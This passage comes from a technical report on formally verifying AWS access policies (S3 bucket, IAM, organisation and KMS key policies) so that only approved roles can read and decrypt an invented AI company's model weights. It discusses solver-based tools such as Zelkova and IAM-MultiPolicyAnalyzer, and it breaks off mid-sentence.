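In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik Devireddy argued that access policies probably don't need the formal guarantees a solver provides. Devireddy, who had rebuilt a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper, still encouraged companies to try such tools but wanted them to be realistic about the benefits.

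There is a reasonable case for the alternative, pattern matching, which searches the text of a policy for known mistakes. D'Antoni and colleagues classed about 71% of their policies as trivial, leaving only the rest for the solvers. Pattern checks have also improved. AWS now warns policy writers about using ForAllValues on a key that holds only one value, which is the engineer's mistake in the invented company. It also warns them about condition keys that can't be trusted, like Alice's name.

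But pattern matching can give wrong results when statements interact. Suppose a simple check flags any policy with an allow statement that admits everybody unconditionally. In one of AWS's examples, the first statement lets everybody read a bucket and the second denies everybody outside one organisation. The check flags this policy as public, although only members of the organisation can read the bucket.

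False alarms waste time, but missing someone's access can let them steal the weights. Hacking the Cloud, an online guide to attacks on cloud services, describes a trust policy that was supposed to deny everybody except one role. The policy used "allow" instead of "deny", so everybody except that role could take on the permissions. According to the guide, some commercial scanners may miss such a policy. The simple check would miss it too, because the allow statement has a condition.

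| Policy | Result of the simple check | Who gets access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow everybody, but deny everybody outside one organisation | Flagged | Members of the organisation |
| Allow any user who meets the six restrictions on "Alice" | Passed | Anybody who sets up a matching user |
| Allow everybody whose name is not that of the intended role | Passed | Everybody except the intended role |
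| Allow everybody, with ForAllValues on a list of approved names | Passed | Anybody who sends an anonymous request |

A better pattern check could get all four right, but someone has to think of each mistake before writing a pattern for it. The solver found the fault in the engineer's policy by applying the general rule for missing keys, without a special rule for ForAllValues on PrincipalArn.

The company could make pattern matching reliable, though, by requiring every allow statement in the bucket policy to list principals by name and rejecting any policy that lists one outside the approved set. Conditions and deny statements can only narrow the access that these statements give, so a short script enforcing the rule would be sound, meaning that it would never miss an access that the policy allows. It would reject some harmless policies, including the one that excludes everybody outside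 one organisation. It would also reject the invented company's present policy, which names account 222 as a whole. If the company accepts these restrictions, Devireddy is right that it doesn't need a solver for this one document. However, a single bucket policy is the easiest case, and the script doesn't check who gets access through other policies.

Devireddy also warned that verification is only as strong as its specification, and that comparing two policies makes broad claims difficult to write. This is a more serious problem for the invented company, whose bound restricts GetObject but allows everyone to do anything else. Amazon's storage service has a separate action, GetObjectVersion, for reading a particular version of a file. If the bucket policy let outsiders use it, they could read the weight files and the proof would still succeed. The bound has to restrict every action that returns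 an object's contents.

Rungta (2022), a director of applied science at AWS, agrees in *A billion SMT queries a day* that a correct answer is useful only if the question is right. Rungta gives this as the reason AWS's services put standard questions to Zelkova for their customers. That works for "is this bucket public?", but AWS can't know which roles an AI company has approved, so the company has to write the question about those roles itself.

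### Building a tool outside Amazon

A company can also build its own analyser. Stedi, which stores and processes data for other businesses on AWS, wanted to prove that its employees could never access customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the tool Stedi built for this with Z3, mostly using formulas that Backes and colleagues had published.

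The tool compares each role's permissions with a test policy and puts the role in one of three classes:

- Allowed: the role can do everything in the test policy.
- Prohibited: the role can do nothing in the test policy.
- Inconclusive: usually, the role can do some of it.

In one run, the test policy covered reading and writing any file. Jeon and colleagues expected three of the non-customer roles to be allowed and all the others to be prohibited. The tool also reported one role as inconclusive, which they hadn't expected. That role could use any storage action beginning with "Get" on any resource, but couldn't write.

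A role like that would be a serious finding for an AI company, because a thief only has to read the weights. The company should therefore test reading separately from writing. That test would put Stedi's unexpected role in the "allowed" class, so it would not look like a borderline case.

Stedi's tool was slower than Zelkova. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. Jeon and colleagues had also seen checks that took a minute or more. Much of the slowness came from wildcards, because the tool turned all of them into regular expressions, even where Zelkova uses simpler constraints.

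The tool also covered less of the policy language. It left out conditions. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement only makes an analyser report too much access, but ignoring one on a deny statement makes it treat the denial as absolute, so it can miss people who still have access. The tool couldn't read resource policies either, so it couldn't have checked the invented company's bucket policy, though Jeon and colleagues expected no difficulty in adding support for resource policies.

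## Combining bucket, role and organisation policies

The bucket policy alone gives the wrong list of who can read the invented company's weights. It admits all of account 222, so the list would include Deploy, even though Deploy has no identity policy for the bucket. The list would omit Backup, which gets its permission from its own identity policy and isn't mentioned in the bucket policy. Producing a correct list requires evaluating every policy that affects a request, as the authorization engine does.

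AWS designed Zelkova to analyse one policy at a time. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a tool that uses Zelkova to analyse several policies together. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the part of AWS that handles permissions.

### Why separate results aren't enough

The obvious method is to analyse each policy separately and join the results with "and" or "or". Barnett and colleagues use a small example to show why this fails. A role called Ace tries to read an object in a bucket called Photo, which belongs to a different account. There are three cases:

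- **Case A:** The bucket policy allows Ace's account as a whole to read objects. Ace has no identity policy.
- **Case B:** Ace's identity policy allows reading objects in Photo. The bucket has no policy.
- **Case C:** Ace's identity policy and the bucket policy both exist, as described above.

The engine allows the request only in Case C. In Case A, the bucket's owner has given Ace's account access, but nobody in that account has passed the permission on to Ace. In Case B, an administrator has given Ace permission to read somebody else's bucket, but the owner hasn't agreed.

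If an analyst runs Zelkova on each policy with Ace as the principal, the results are:

| Case | Identity policy allows Ace | Bucket policy allows Ace | Engine's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | No | Deny |
| B | Yes | No | Deny |
| C | Yes | No | Allow |

The bucket policy's result is "no" even in Case C, because the policy names Ace's account and not Ace. Joining the results with "and" would therefore miss Ace's access in Case C. If they were joined with "or", the analysis would wrongly report access in Case B. This second mistake would make the analysis useless, since anyone can open an AWS account and write an identity policy in it that allows reading every bucket in the world.

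Cases B and C have the same two results but different decisions, so no rule that uses only those results can get both cases right.

A similar problem arises within one account. The invented company's bucket policy allows Inference by name, so Inference can read the files even if its identity policy has no statement about the bucket, but not if that policy has a statement denying access. Recording only that the identity policy doesn't allow the request would miss this difference, so the analysis has to distinguish an implicit deny, where no statement matches the request, from an explicit deny, where a deny statement matches it.

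### Evaluating one policy under different principals

What the table leaves out is whether the bucket policy allows Ace's account. An account that has permission to use a resource can delegate it, which means passing it on to its own users and roles. The analysis therefore has to evaluate the bucket policy twice, with Ace as the principal and with Ace's account as the principal. Barnett and colleagues give a simplified version of the engine's algorithm for this kind of request:

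1. Evaluate the bucket policy for Ace, the bucket policy for Ace's account, and the identity policy for Ace. Each evaluation returns "allow", "implicit deny" or "explicit deny".
2. If any evaluation returns "explicit deny", deny the request.
3. Otherwise, allow the request if the identity policy allows Ace and the bucket policy allows either Ace or Ace's account.

The bucket policy allows Ace's account in Cases A and C but not in Case B. With that extra result, the algorithm gives the right decision in all three cases.

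If a bucket policy denies an account, none of the account's users can read the bucket, whatever their identity policies allow, according to AWS's *Examples of policies for delegating access*. Step 2 therefore includes the account.

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer converts this logic into a formula for the solver. It first builds a short program in a small language that Barnett and colleagues designed for the purpose. The main instruction in that language takes a principal, an action, a resource, a policy and an outcome, and it is true when the policy gives that outcome for that request. The program for Case C uses the instruction three times, once for each evaluation in the algorithm. Zelkova supplies the formula for each policy, and the analyser fills in the principal. If "home" stands for the number of Ace's account, the combined formula is:

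> ("home/Ace" = "home/Ace" and action = "GetObject" and resource begins with "Photo/")
>
> and
>
> (("home/Ace" = "home" and action = "GetObject") or ("home" = "home" and action = "GetObject"))

The top line comes from the identity policy. The bottom line contains the bucket policy twice, with Ace as the principal on the left of the "or" and Ace's account on the right. The left side is false, because "home/Ace" and "home" are different strings, but the right side is true for any read request. The whole formula therefore reduces to

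> action = "GetObject" and resource begins with "Photo/"

so Ace can read every object in the bucket.

Only the principal may change between evaluations, and the rest of the request must stay the same, as another of AWS's examples shows. The owner of a message queue lets a second account send and receive messages between noon and 3 p.m. on one day. An administrator in the second account then gives a group of users permission to do anything with the queue at any time. The users can still only send and receive messages, and only during those three hours, because an account can't delegate more access than it has.

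To reproduce this, the formulas for the two policies must share variables for the time and the action. If each policy had its own time variable, the solver could choose 1 p.m. for the queue policy and midnight for the identity policy, and wrongly report that someone has access at midnight. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer keeps these shared variables consistent across its calls to Zelkova.

Some requests need more than two evaluations of the bucket policy. When a program takes on a role, the engine treats the program's requests as coming from a role session, a temporary identity with its own name. A session of TrainJob could get permission from a bucket policy that names the session, the role or account 222. The analyser also follows these longer chains. It checks the type of principal because users, roles and sessions have different chains.

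Barnett and colleagues wrote their model so that each line corresponds to a line of the engine's source code, which also made it practical to test the model against the engine. They did not translate the code directly into formulas because AWS wrote it to handle about a billion requests a second, and they expected the resulting formulas to be hard for both people and solvers to work with. AWS's documentation is easier to read, but it does not follow the code closely enough to base the model on.

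### One account or two

The same policies can give different results depending on whether the principal and the bucket share an account. Provided that no policy explicitly denies the request, the rules for a bucket are:

> same account: the identity policy allows the role, or the bucket policy allows the role
>
> different accounts: the identity policy allows the role, and the bucket policy allows the role or its account

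AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two separate evaluations when the principal and the bucket are in different accounts. In the principal's account, AWS evaluates the identity policy and anything that limits it. In the bucket's account, it evaluates the bucket policy and anything that limits it.

Before applying these rules to the invented company, the analyst has to change one part of the bucket policy's formula. The test for outside access treated the entry for account 222 as covering every name that begins with "222/". That was safe because it could only overstate who had access. For an exact answer, the entry should match only "222", the account itself, and the rule for different accounts then deals with delegation. The results for the company's seven roles are:

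| Role | Bucket policy allows the role | Bucket policy allows its account | Identity policy allows reading | Can read the objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111/Inference | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 111/Copier | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 111/Backup | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 111/KeyAdmin | No | No | No | No |
| 222/TrainJob | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 222/Eval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 222/Deploy | No | Yes | No | No |

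Five roles can read the stored objects: Inference, Copier, Backup, TrainJob and Eval. Backup and Eval aren't in the approved set, so a solver looking for an unapproved reader would return one of them as a witness. The company's claim is about principals that can both read and decrypt, so this result doesn't disprove it.

Each account's root user can also read the objects. The root user of account 111 has full access by default. The root user of account 222 needs only the bucket policy's entry, because Amazon's storage service skips the check in the requester's own account when a root user makes the request, as AWS explains. AWS also notes that an account's full name in a policy file delegates permission to the entire account, although the name ends in "root" and could easily be read as referring only to the root user.

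Proving that a bucket policy allows only approved roles doesn't prove that only those roles can read the bucket. The engineer's repaired policy allows only the three approved roles and meets the stricter bound. If the company adopted it, Eval would lose access, since a role in another account needs permission from both the bucket policy and its own identity policy. But Backup could still read the weights, because its identity policy is enough within account 111.

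The company could keep Backup out by adding a statement to the bucket policy that denies access to everybody except the approved roles. AWS gives a sample policy of this kind. The explicit deny would override Backup's identity policy and also stop both root users from reading the objects. But Backup could then no longer make safety copies of the weights, so the company would have to decide whether it wants those copies.

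### Organisation policies as caps

An organisation policy can remove access that the other policies grant. With these caps included, the condition for a request *r* is

> allowed(*r*) = (no policy explicitly denies *r*) and (every cap that applies allows *r*) and granted(*r*)

where granted(*r*) is the rule for one account or two accounts, whichever applies.

AWS has two types of organisation policy that limit access. A service control policy limits what the principals in an account can do. A resource control policy limits what anyone, including people outside the organisation, can do to an account's resources, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*.

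The difference matters when a company chooses where to put a ban. The table below shows the effect of an organisation policy that denies reads of the weights bucket to all unapproved roles. The bucket policy mistakenly grants access to the stranger, a role in an account outside the organisation.

| Type and place of the ban | Backup | Eval | Stranger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service control policy on account 111 | Blocked | Can read | Can read |
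| Service control policy on account 222 | Can read | Blocked | Can read |
| Resource control policy on account 111 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A resource control policy on the account that owns the weights bucket is therefore more useful for limiting access to the bucket than a service control policy. Service control policies are still useful for limiting what else TrainJob or Eval can do.

A company's accounts form a tree, with the whole organisation at the top and groups of accounts, called organisational units, below it. The company can set service control policies (SCPs) at several levels of this tree. AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that a request needs an allow at every level from the top down to the account, but one policy's allow is enough at each level. A deny at any level blocks the request for every account at or below that level.

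In one of AWS's scenarios, the top level has two policies. One allows IAM and the virtual machine service, and the other allows file storage and monitoring. Accounts further down can use all four services but no others, even though the lower-level policies allow everything. An analyser that required both top-level policies to allow a request would wrongly report that the accounts could use nothing. For a company trying to protect weights, missing real access is more dangerous than reporting access that doesn't exist.

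Both types of cap exempt the management account, which runs the organisation. Service control policies don't limit its users or roles, and resource control policies don't limit its resources, so they couldn't protect the company's weights bucket if it were kept there. Neither type restricts service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. An analysis that applied the caps to these roles could therefore wrongly report that they had no access.

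In September 2025, AWS let service control policies use the full policy language (AWS, 2025). Their allow statements can now include conditions, name individual resources, and use "NotAction", which allows every action except those listed. Caps can now be more precise, but they can also contain the kind of faulty condition that the invented company's engineer put in the bucket policy. Checking such a policy by eye is less reliable than when allow statements could only list services and actions.

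### When a permissions boundary applies

A permissions boundary is a policy that limits the permissions a single user or role can get from its identity policy. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows file storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her identity policy allows only the creation of new users. The two policies allow no actions in common, so Shirley can't do anything until an administrator changes one of them.

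It would be natural to treat a boundary as another cap that every request must satisfy. This is right for permissions from identity policies, and an explicit deny in a boundary always blocks the request. But when a bucket policy in the same account grants the permission, the effect of an implicit deny in the boundary depends on how the bucket policy identifies the requester:

| Who the bucket policy allows | Does an implicit deny in the boundary block the request? |
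| --- | --- |
| A role, by name | Yes |
| A particular session of a role | No |
| A user, by name | No |
| Everybody, on condition that PrincipalArn is the role's name | No |

The engineer at the invented company changed the bucket policy from naming roles directly to admitting everyone with an approved PrincipalArn. If Inference had a boundary that didn't allow reading from storage, the boundary would stop it from reading the weights under the original policy but not under the engineer's version, even after the repair. Both the original and repaired policies allow Inference, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that the boundary no longer blocked it.

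The boundary works more simply for TrainJob and Eval because they are in a different account from the bucket. Their own account must allow each request, and it does so only if the identity policy and any boundary both allow it.

Session policies are another kind of cap. A program can supply one when it requests temporary credentials for a role, to give itself fewer permissions than the role has. An analyst who wants to know the most that TrainJob could ever do should ignore session policies, because the next program to use the role may not supply one.

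### Speed and agreement with the earlier method

Barnett and colleagues timed a million randomly chosen requests to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer from several of Amazon's services. The median request took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. At the median speed, a company with 10,000 users and roles could check each of them against a weights bucket in about half an hour, even if it ran the checks one after another.

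Some of this speed comes from work the analyser does before it calls a solver. It simplifies comparisons whose results are already known, such as "home/Ace" = "home". It also caches Zelkova's formulas for individual policies and leaves out bucket policy statements that can't apply to the principal in question.

Barnett and colleagues also compared the analyser with an earlier method that one of Amazon's security tools had used. The tool's developers had written their own code to merge several policies into one for Zelkova to analyse. The two methods gave the same answer on all 3,819 requests from the tool. The new analyser took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, and for 99% of the requests the difference was no more than 332 milliseconds.

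The agreement is reassuring, but the comparison covered only identity policies and service control policies. These are simple to combine because a service control policy only limits what an identity policy grants. The requests didn't include bucket policies, so they didn't test delegation between accounts, the feature that made a new model necessary. The evidence that the analyser handles delegation correctly comes from separate tests against the engine itself.

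The security tool's developers switched to the new analyser even though it took longer, because they valued those tests and the old code couldn't analyse resource policies.

### How Amazon uses the analyser

That security tool is the nearest published precedent for checking access to a weights bucket. Amazon stores some highly sensitive customer data, including payment and health records, and wants only a small number of applications to access it. The tool regularly runs IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to find every principal that can access any of this data. The analyser evaluates each principal's identity policies together with the resource policies on the data and any organisation policies.

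An AI company would want nearly the same thing, with the weights in place of the customer records and the approved set in place of the list of applications. The tool's existence shows that Amazon considers such checks practical and worth running. Barnett and colleagues don't report how many unexpected principals it has found, so we can't tell from their account how much unwanted access the checks remove.

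Another Amazon tool uses the analyser to check changes to the company's service control policies before they take effect. It checks that the new policies won't permit access that should never be allowed or remove permissions that applications need. The invented company could run both checks before adding its ban on unapproved readers, to confirm that Backup and Eval lose access and that Inference, Copier and TrainJob keep it. A mistake in a cap could stop the company from serving its model. Services that set up resources in customers' accounts also use the analyser, to check beforehand whether a policy will block them.

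IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer runs as an internal service at Amazon and handles about two million requests a week. An outside company can't easily copy it, because AWS keeps the engine's code private and the published algorithm covers only part of what the engine does. In June 2025, AWS released a feature for customers that serves the same purpose (AWS, 2025). It evaluates identity, resource and organisation policies together and lists the users and roles in an organisation that can access chosen storage buckets or databases. According to AWS, security teams previously had to review such access by hand or rely on pattern matching.

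## Including the decryption key

The storage policies let five of the invented company's roles read the encrypted weight files, but only three of those roles can decrypt them. Decryption permission depends on a separate policy with stricter rules.

### Why a reader needs two permissions

A key management service holds encryption keys and uses them for people and programs that have permission. Amazon's is called KMS. Passing terabytes of weights through it would be impractical, so the storage service encrypts the files itself. AWS describes the steps:

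1. The storage service asks KMS for a data key, which will encrypt one file.
2. KMS generates the data key and returns it in two forms, one plain and one encrypted with the company's own key.
3. The storage service encrypts the file with the plain data key and then removes that key from memory.
4. It stores the encrypted data key alongside the file.

When somebody requests the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to KMS, which decrypts the key. The storage service can then decrypt the file and deliver it.

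The reader only requests the object, and the storage service sends the decrypt request. According to AWS, the reader doesn't have to name the key but does need permission to decrypt with it. If Eval tries to download the weights, the request fails and Eval doesn't receive even an encrypted copy. Two insiders therefore can't get around the rule by having one download encrypted files and the other decrypt them.

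### Asking about both requests at once

To disprove the company's claim, the solver has to find an unapproved principal *p* and an object *o* in the weights bucket for which

> allowed(*p* reads *o*) and allowed(*p* decrypts with the key for *o*) and not approved(*p*)

Each "allowed" covers all the policies that apply to that request. The formula also has to link the two requests, or the solver will combine permissions that don't work together.

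The principal must be the same in both requests. If each request had its own principal variable, the solver could combine Eval's permission to read with Inference's permission to decrypt, and report access that no principal has.

The decrypt request must also come through the storage service. A key policy can include a condition called ViaService, which allows decryption only for requests that arrive through a particular Amazon service. Suppose the key policy let Backup decrypt only through a database service. Backup couldn't read the weights, but the solver would report that it could if the formula left the service open. If the formula instead treated every decrypt request as a direct call to KMS, the solver would miss a role that can decrypt only through the storage service.

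Finally, both requests must be for the same object. When KMS encrypts data, it can attach a set of labels called an encryption context, and decryption fails unless the request supplies the same labels. By default, AWS uses the stored object's full name as the label. Policies can test this label, so a company can use one key for several kinds of data and still give people access to only some of it.

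For example, the company might use the same key for a second bucket, called "results", and let Eval decrypt only when the context begins with "results/". Without a link between the requests, the solver could return this false witness:

> read request: principal = "222/Eval", resource = "weights/part-001"
>
> decrypt request: principal = "222/Eval", context = "results/run-7"

Adding the constraint that the context equals the name of the object removes it.

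That constraint is wrong for buckets that use Bucket Keys. With this option, KMS issues a short-lived key for the bucket, and the storage service uses it to create the data keys. This can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. But the context is then the bucket's name, so conditions that test for an object's name stop working.

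If the condition stops matching in an allow statement, a role loses access and somebody will probably notice, but in a deny statement, a role can gain access without causing any error. Suppose TrainJob may decrypt everything in the bucket except one unreleased model, which a deny statement identifies by its object name. Once new files use Bucket Keys, that statement no longer matches them, and TrainJob can decrypt the next version of the model. Files already in the bucket don't switch to Bucket Keys, so the analysis has to allow for both kinds of file.

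Bucket Keys also delay the effect of policy changes. The storage service fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester, but AWS notes that later requests using this key are not checked against the key policy. A role that has just lost permission to decrypt may therefore still be able to read the weights for a limited time, even though the solver correctly reports that the new policy excludes it.

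A simpler method is to list everybody who can read the objects and everybody who can decrypt, and take the names on both lists. If both lists are complete, this misses nobody who can do both, but it can report too many names. For example, a role that can read only the weights and decrypt only the results would be on both lists, although it can't get usable files from either bucket.

### How a key policy differs from a bucket policy

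A bucket doesn't need a policy, but every KMS key has exactly one. Within one account, an identity policy is enough to give a role access to a bucket, but it counts for a key only if the key policy hands that authority to the account. Provided that no policy explicitly denies the request, the rule for a key within one account is:

> the key policy allows the role, or (the key policy allows the account and the identity policy allows the role)

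However, AWS notes that an identity policy can always deny access, whether or not the key policy mentions the account.

Across accounts, the key follows the same rule as the bucket, as AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* explains, so TrainJob needs permission from both the key policy and its own identity policy. It has both. The results for all seven roles are:

| Role | Can read the objects | Key policy allows the role | Identity policy allows decrypting | Can decrypt | Can decrypt if the key policy also allows account 111 |
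| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111/Inference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 111/Copier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 111/Backup | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 111/KeyAdmin | No | No | No | No | No |
| 222/TrainJob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 222/Eval | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 222/Deploy | No | No | No | No | No |

Three roles can decrypt, and all three can also read the objects. They are the three roles in the approved set, so the solver finds no witness and the company's claim holds.

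The last column shows the effect of adding the account-wide statement that the company left out. Backup's permission to decrypt with all keys now counts, so four roles can get the weights. The solver would return Backup as a witness, although the statement doesn't mention Backup and nobody has changed Backup's own policy. The statement also gives access to the root user of account 111.

Many companies probably have this statement in their key policies, because AWS includes it by default. A company that accepts the default and has a backup role with broad permissions would be in the same position as the invented company with four readers.

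Leaving the statement out also makes the key easier to check. If the key policy doesn't delegate to the account, everyone who can decrypt must appear in that policy, except people with grants, which are covered below. With the statement, an analyst has to examine every identity policy in account 111.

As a compromise, the company could limit the statement to managing the key and leave out decryption, because the account can delegate only the actions that the statement lists. Administrators could then recover control of the key if somebody deleted KeyAdmin, and Backup still couldn't decrypt. But identity policies could also give other people permission to edit the key policy.

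An asterisk in place of the principal is much more dangerous. AWS's *Examining the key policy* warns that such an allow statement, if unconditional, gives access to every identity in every AWS account, provided its own account grants it the corresponding permission. It still wouldn't let an anonymous stranger read the weights, because AWS requires requests for KMS-encrypted objects to be signed with valid credentials. That requirement would have stopped the anonymous request that got past the engineer's faulty bucket policy.

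### Grants outside the policies

Finding everyone who can decrypt requires checking KMS grants as well as the key policy and all the relevant identity policies. A grant is a separate permission, attached to a key, that lets a single principal carry out certain operations, such as decrypting. AWS allows up to 50,000 grants on one key, and the recipient can be in another account or organisation.

Suppose somebody creates a grant that lets Eval decrypt with the weights key. Eval already has permission to read the objects, so it can now download the weights. None of the company's policies has changed, and a solver that examines only those policies will still report that the claim is true.

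Grants are common because Amazon's own services use them to work with encrypted data. A grant's permissions can be narrow. In an example on the AWS Security Blog, a grant lets the database service use a key only when the encryption context contains the identifier of a particular database. An analyser has to include such limits in its formula, or it will report that a grant gives access to the weights when it doesn't.

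A grant can only allow access, and an explicit deny in a policy overrides it. The company could add a statement to the key policy that denies decryption to everybody except the three approved roles. This would exclude Eval even with a grant, and Backup even with the account-wide statement. It would also block any Amazon service that had a legitimate grant to decrypt, so the company would need to check for those first.

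Another option is to control who can create grants and for whom. This matters because a principal whose permission to create grants comes from a policy can grant operations that it can't perform itself. AWS offers a policy condition that restricts who can receive a grant. If every permission to create grants for the weights key limits recipients to Inference, Copier and TrainJob, a solver can prove from the policies that no new grant will give anyone else access. The company still has to check existing grants, which it can list with the ListGrants operation, as AWS's *Examining grants* describes.

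People often use grants for temporary permissions. Somebody could also create a grant, download the weights and delete the grant between periodic checks of the list, which might then not reveal the download. Restricting who can receive grants prevents such a download.

### Whether analysers read grants

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which uses Zelkova, has separate analysers for external and internal access. The external analyser reports access by anybody outside an account or organisation that the customer chooses to trust. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*, in the edition for AWS's regions in China, confirms that this analyser reads both key policies and grants.

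The internal analyser is the feature that AWS released in June 2025 for storage buckets and databases. The same guide doesn't list encryption keys among the resources that this analyser supports. The combined coverage for the weights key is:

| Change to the key | External analyser trusting only account 111 | External analyser trusting the whole organisation | Internal analyser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
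| Grant to a stranger's account | Reports it | Reports it | Doesn't cover keys |
| Grant to Eval | Reports it | Doesn't report it | Doesn't cover keys |
| Account-wide statement that admits Backup | Doesn't report it | Doesn't report it | Doesn't cover keys |

For this purpose, the company should trust only account 111. Neither analyser would report Backup, so the company has to check that case separately. They also would not report every grant to Amazon's services, since AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says the external analyser leaves out AWS service principals.

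The company's strict key policy also blocks the analyser, which can read the policy and the list of grants only if the policy lets it. Otherwise it reports an "Access Denied" error. AWS describes almost the same case, in which the key policy names only one administrator's role. The company can fix this by adding a statement that lets the analyser's own role view the key's details, policy and grants. This role can't decrypt anything, so adding it doesn't affect the claim about the weights.

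For the invented company, checking the key by hand is practical. The key policy names three roles that may decrypt and doesn't delegate to account 111. If the list of grants contains no other recipients, only the approved roles can decrypt. That proves the claim without analysing the bucket, because nobody can get the decrypted weights without permission to use the key. The joint query is necessary when people outside the approved set have a good reason to use the same key for other data.

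### When encryption doesn't narrow access

Since January 2023, Amazon's storage service has encrypted all new objects, by default with keys that it manages itself. These keys protect against somebody who steals a disk from a data centre, but the service decrypts the file for any principal with the storage permissions, as KodeKloud's training guide *Demo S3 Encryption* notes. If the weights were encrypted this way, Backup and Eval could both download them.

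If a customer asks for KMS encryption without choosing a key, the storage service uses a key that AWS creates and manages in the customer's account. Other accounts can't use this key to read the files, so Eval would lose access, but so would TrainJob. The company can decide who may decrypt only if it manages the key itself.

It also needs to make sure that every weight file uses that key. An upload can specify a different one, so two files in the same bucket may have different readers. Suppose the company lets TrainJob save new weights to the bucket. If TrainJob identifies the key by an alias, a short name that stands for a key, KMS looks up the alias in account 222 and may find a key there. AWS warns that the file can then be encrypted with the uploader's key. Anyone with permission to decrypt with that key and read the bucket can read the new weights, and the strict key policy in account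 111 does not restrict them.

The company can prevent this with a bucket policy that denies uploads unless they specify the right key by its full name. Weight files already in the bucket need a separate check because the upload rule doesn't affect them. The access policies alone don't show which key protects an existing file, so the analyst has to give the solver that information.

### RAND's requirements for keys

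RAND's first security level (SL1) requires at least 128-bit encryption. The second (SL2) raises this to 256 bits and requires the company to keep all keys in a key management system. A longer key makes the encryption harder to break, but it doesn't stop Backup from using the key if the policies allow it.

SL3 requires that devices holding the keys don't run less secure applications or serve other organisations. It also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should protect the weights if the other fails completely. The company's key policy meets this test for the claim about the approved set, since it excludes Backup and Eval without relying on the bucket policy. The storage policies don't, because they let both roles read the objects. To fix this, the company would have to prove separately that only approved roles can read the objects and that only approved roles can decrypt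 them.

Even then, the two layers might not be independent enough, because the same provider enforces both and an attacker who takes over an approved role gets through both.

At SL4 the key stays inside protected hardware, and at SL5 RAND adds an "irrecoverable key policy". Under this policy, if somebody loses the password or security key that gives access, the data are permanently lost, and there must be no other way to ask for access. RAND is concerned that people in operations or legal departments sometimes have emergency access to every encryption key, which gives an attacker a way around the other defences.

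An ordinary KMS key doesn't meet the SL5 rule, because a company that locks itself out can still ask AWS for help. Removing the account-wide statement closes the recovery route through the account's administrators, but not the one through AWS. A solver wouldn't find that route, because it depends on what AWS's support staff can do, not on the customer's policies. AWS also supports keys held outside its systems, which the customer is responsible for not losing. Using one could bring a company closer to RAND's rule, but if the company lost its only key, it would also lose the weights.

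## Listing everyone with access

When a solver finds unapproved access, it returns a single witness. For the invented company's bucket policy, the witness might be Eval or 222/x, a role that nobody has created. An administrator who fixes that case still doesn't know how many others remain. Somebody who takes over a bucket without a written approved set has no claim for the solver to test. Both need to know who can read the bucket.

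*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for answering that question. Zelkova could already test a claim, but customers had to work out which claims mattered, write them as queries and interpret the results. The newer method summarises a policy in a few statements called findings, such as "anyone in account 222 has access". The customer only has to decide whether the access described in each finding is intended.

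### Why a list of requests won't work

Trying every possible request is impractical for listing who has access, just as it is for proving a claim, and the resulting list would be too long for anyone to read.

Asking the solver for one witness after another doesn't work either, because once the analyst has excluded 222/x, the solver can return 222/y, then 222/z, and so on almost without end. A usable list therefore has to describe many requests at once. Margrave, an earlier tool for analysing firewalls, could list every scenario that showed a given behaviour, but Backes and colleagues consider this impractical for AWS because the AWS policy language is much richer.

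### Sorting requests into classes

The example in the 2020 paper is a policy with three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

The method first collects the values that the policy mentions, which here are networks A and B and organisations 1 and 2. The policy treats all other networks alike because it doesn't mention any of them, and the same goes for all other organisations. That leaves three possibilities for the network and three for the organisation, so every request falls into one of nine classes. One solver query per class gives these results:

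| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Five classes have access. A summary that listed all five would be longer than necessary, since "anyone on network A" describes the whole top row. The number of classes also multiplies with each new kind of condition. A policy that tests six details of a request and lists ten values for each would have 11⁶ classes, or nearly 1.8 million.

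### Splitting a class only when necessary

Stratified abstraction starts with the class of all requests and splits it into narrower classes only when they can replace it. For each class, the method uses the solver to find out whether

> the policy allows a request that is in this class but in none of its narrower classes.

If such a request exists, the narrower classes would miss it, so the whole class becomes a finding. Otherwise the method splits the class and tests the parts, skipping any part that lies inside an existing finding. In the example, this takes three rounds:

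1. The class of all requests has four narrower classes: network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2. A request outside all four comes from some other network and some other organisation, and the policy denies it. The method therefore splits the class into those four.
2. Network A becomes a finding because the policy allows requests from there by organisations it doesn't mention. Organisation 2 becomes a finding because its members have access from networks the policy doesn't mention. Network B and organisation 1 both fail the test, so the method splits them.
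3. The parts are network A with organisation 1, network B with organisation 1, and network B with organisation 2. Only network B with organisation 1 lies outside the existing findings. The policy allows it and it can't be split further, so it becomes a finding.

For network A in the second round, the solver looks for a request *r* that satisfies

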